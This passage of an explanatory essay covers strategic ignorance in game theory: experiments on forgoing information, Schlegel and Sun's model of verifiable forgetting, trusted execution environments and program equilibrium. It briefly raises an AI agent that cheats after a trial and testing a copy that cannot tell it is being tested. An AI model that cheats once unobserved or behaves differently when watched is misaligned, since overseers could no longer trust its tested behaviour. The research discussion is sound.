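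Bobble could keep its memory if it left a deposit of more than $1 that it would forfeit by cheating after the trial. Alice wouldn't have to be sure that the deposit was real. If she expects $1 from an honest Bobble and nothing from a dishonest one, she should trust Bobble as long as she thinks it is more than 10% likely to be honest. This threshold is far below the 60% needed in the coin case because Alice has little to lose.

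Letting Alice test Bobble might also work. Berker and colleagues cite earlier research in which, in games of trust, everyone benefits if one player can simulate another. If Alice could run a copy of Bobble through both stages, she could see whether it cheats after the trial, provided the copy couldn't tell it was being tested.

### Experiments with visible ignorance

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested whether people understand that ignorance can help them in this way. They created three environments, one with two games of common interest, one with two games of conflicting interest, and one with a game of each type. The experimenters paired participants, showed them both games, and asked each person whether they wanted to learn, for free, which game they were playing. The experimenters then told each person their partner's choice before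 the pair played.

A made-up pair of games shows how refusing to learn can help. Suppose both games are equally likely and the partner doesn't know which one is being played. If the partner cooperates, a player who cheats gains $1 in the first game and loses $3 in the second. A player who doesn't know which game it is would lose $1 on average by cheating, so they cooperate. An informed player cheats in the first game and cooperates in the second. If the partner gains $4 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses $6 by cooperating with a cheat, the partner will cooperate with the uninformed player but refuse to deal with the informed one.

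Kandel and colleagues found that participants understood that giving up information could lead their partner to cooperate more. Participants gave it up as readily as the theory predicts for rational players. The experiment compared the same people in different situations and also compared different groups. Participants chose only between knowing and not knowing, so the results support the claim that people value ignorance others can see, but don't show that people would prefer it to a promise others could verify.

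An earlier experiment suggests that people may need practice before they commit to avoiding information. Poulsen and Roos (2010) had pairs bargain over a sum of money. One player made a demand, and the other could commit beforehand not to see it. In a standard game of this kind, both players get what they demand if the demands fit within the total, and otherwise they get nothing. A responder who sees a demand for 90% does best to ask for the remaining 10%, so the first player can safely demand nearly everything. If the responder can't see the demand, a high demand can't make them ask for less. Participants did learn to avoid the information, but only after playing for a long time.

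Agents' ability to stay visibly ignorant also affects anyone who decides what information they receive. Taneva and Wiseman, in *Strategic ignorance and information design*, study agents that can publicly commit not to view their private signals. A designer who assumes that everyone will look may get a very different outcome from the one intended, even when trying to help the agents. To make them willing to look, the designer may have to include redundant or even counterproductive information.

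### Forgetting in secure hardware

People can't prove that they have forgotten something, and a computer program could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun ask what would change if an agent could prove it. Their model takes an ordinary game and gives a player an imaginary pill, X, which can be taken once. A player who takes it permanently loses the information needed to distinguish certain situations. The pill can also stop the player from retaining things it would have seen later. Taking X has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. The player remembers taking it, and the other players see it do so, so they can respond to its ignorance.

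One application is to a puzzle Kenneth Arrow described about selling information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying for it, but once they have inspected it, they already have it and don't need to pay. With the pill X, the buyer can pay into escrow, inspect the information, and get the money back only after forgetting it. The buyer may also want the seller to take the pill after the sale, so that the seller can't sell the information to someone else.

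X can also protect a player from pressure. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a rug is worth $12,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to the vendor. The buyer offers $4,000 and the vendor asks for $10,000. Each thinks the other may be too stubborn ever to give in, so both hold out for a while to look stubborn. The buyer is willing to give in at any moment, including the start, so on average the game is worth only the $2,000 the buyer would gain by paying $10,000 at once.

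If the buyer takes X and keeps forgetting how long the standoff has lasted, holding out no longer makes the vendor look more stubborn. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the vendor sees this and accepts $4,000, leaving the buyer a gain of $8,000. A buyer who could visibly commit to never paying more than $4,000 would do as well without losing their memory. The example assumes only the buyer has the pill.

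Sometimes forgetting helps only if a whole group does it. Schlegel and Sun describe a mafia that kills anyone who offers it too little, to frighten the next business owner into paying more. If only one owner forgets the past killings, he gains nothing, because the mafia will still kill to frighten the others. If all the owners visibly forget, the mafia has no reputation to protect, so it accepts low payments.

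The closest existing thing to X is a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the computer. Even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what happens inside. The hardware can also give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program it is running, through a procedure called *remote attestation*. If that program handles a secret and then deletes it, outsiders have reason to believe the secret is gone. Schlegel and Sun cite a measurement in which such protection slowed AI computations on a recent type of Nvidia chip by no more than 7%. They say some uses are already practical, such as a language model that reads someone's email and passes on only urgent family news.

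Attackers have extracted secrets from these environments by observing how long operations take, which parts of memory a program uses, and what the processor computes in advance. Existing methods can hide a program's memory use, and careful programming can reduce the other leaks. In the model, a player can use X only once and can't make what it forgets depend on how the game has gone, though Schlegel and Sun suggest extending it to allow both. In the coin case, a pill that made forgetting depend on the game could do harm if the agent erased only heads, because it would then know that any result it remembered was tails.

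### Could the hardware prove a policy instead?

Remote attestation shows which program is running, so it can provide evidence that the program follows a policy or that it deletes a fact. In the coin case, a short program could hold the agent's $40, read the coin, and share only on tails. The person who pays the $100 could inspect the program and confirm that the hardware was running it. The agent could then look at the coin too and earn the full 30 + 4n, so it would have no reason to forget the result.

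Schlegel and Sun discuss *program equilibrium*, a related idea in which players commit to source code and read one another's code before they act. They note that this becomes difficult if nobody can inspect the code fully, if its owner can change it afterwards, or if hidden information prevents a complete check. Attestation helps with later changes because the evidence refers to the program that is actually running, but it doesn't make a complicated program easier to understand.

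This gives forgetting an advantage when the agent is a large language model. Attestation can show which model is running, but outsiders can't tell from its billions of parameters how it will act in every situation. They can more easily check that the model never received the coin's result or that the system deleted it. A model without the result can't act on it, however it works inside. In simple cases, a designer can avoid the difficulty by placing a short program between the model and the outside world to control whether the agent shares. The model can then receive the coin's result.

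Neither kind of proof works if the agent can get around the hardware. An agent that deletes the coin's result could look at the coin again or recover the result from a copy elsewhere. An agent that has handed its sharing decision to a program might be able to cancel the payment through its bank. The agent must therefore close off every other source of the fact to prove that it has forgotten, or every other way of acting in the predicted decision to prove that it will follow a policy. Which is easier depends on the case. For example, a coin in plain view is hard to hide, but a bank may agree to make a payment irrevocable.

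When a buyer has to inspect information before buying it, deleting the information looks easier than committing not to use it. A buyer that kept it would have to prove that none of its future decisions would use it, while deletion rules out all those uses at once. Even with good hardware for proving policies, an agent would still have a reason to forget a fact that has many possible uses when the other party objects to nearly all of them.

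### When others penalize knowledge itself

Proof of a policy doesn't help if others respond to what the agent knows, whatever it does with the knowledge. Looking and then following a constant policy is then worth less than following the same policy blind. Suppose someone fines the agent K dollars for having seen the coin. The best commitment is worth 30 + 4n − K, so blinding is better if

K > 20 + 2n.

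The right-hand side is the total loss from blinding, so it is also the largest fine the agent should accept in order to look. With ten side bets, that limit is $40. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will find out the agent has looked, the limit rises to $80.

People may have a reason to punish mere knowledge when they can't observe how someone uses it, even though Yudkowsky argues that such punishment makes them worse off. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a juror who learns of evidence that the court has excluded because the police obtained it illegally. The juror could promise to disregard it, but the court can't check whether the juror does. Schlegel and Sun say the research on how such evidence affects juries is mixed. In experiments with hypothetical cases, jurors leaned toward acquittal after seeing excluded evidence in the defendant's favor, but other excluded evidence didn't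 bias them. A cautious court may still prefer jurors who never heard the evidence.

The penalty can also come from the agent's own preferences. Someone who learns the ending of a TV series enjoys it less, even if they behave exactly as they would have without knowing. No commitment can fix this, because the loss doesn't depend on any later action. Schlegel and Sun suggest that such a person could attend a discussion with the series' creator and then forget any spoilers.

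To make commitment the better choice again, the agent would have to get others to judge it by what it does. If they penalize knowledge only because they can't check the agent's actions, giving them a way to check might be enough. Otherwise, the agent can let someone else hold the information, as a politician does with a blind trust, provided the penalty applies only to what the agent itself knows.

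### When a full policy costs too much to write

The nested-policies argument covers what policies earn but leaves out the cost of choosing, writing and enforcing them. Suppose a policy needs one line for each value the observation could take, and each line costs $3. In the coin case, two lines cost $6, which is less than the $20 or more that blinding loses. But if a report could take 50 values, the policy would cost $150, and if blinding lost only $40, the agent would do better to leave the report unread.

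The agent can usually write far fewer lines, because actions that pass the test for harmless conditioning don't need any. In the coin case, "share on tails" is enough. If working out the exact policy is too hard, the agent can write a single line committing it to share whatever it sees. This earns 10 + 4n, less $3 for the line, so it beats blinding if there are at least two side bets.

A short policy requires the agent to know which decisions others respond to, and finding out may be expensive. If it costs $2.50 to check whether a side bet is safe, and seeing the coin is worth only $2 in that bet, checking isn't worthwhile. An agent with many small decisions like this may do better to avoid learning the fact. Commitment could become the better choice again if the agent found a cheaper test, or one that covers many decisions at once.

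Contracts between people have similar drawbacks. Schlegel and Sun point out that parties to a nondisclosure agreement have to monitor one another and may have to go to court, and that contracts rarely cover every situation. They suggest that negotiators who could verifiably forget would not need such agreements.

Poker programs forget for a related reason. Berker and colleagues note that games of practical interest are often too large to represent exactly, so designers shrink them by letting players forget less important details. The strongest poker algorithms have relied on this. Their designers accept the loss of information so that they can compute a strategy at all, not to influence an opponent.

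Forgetting can also make the best strategy harder to compute. In a game with a single player who remembers everything, a computer can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game, but the problem is NP-hard in general if the player forgets. Forgetting therefore saves computation only if it shrinks the game enough to make up for this. With more computing power, designers can let the program remember more.
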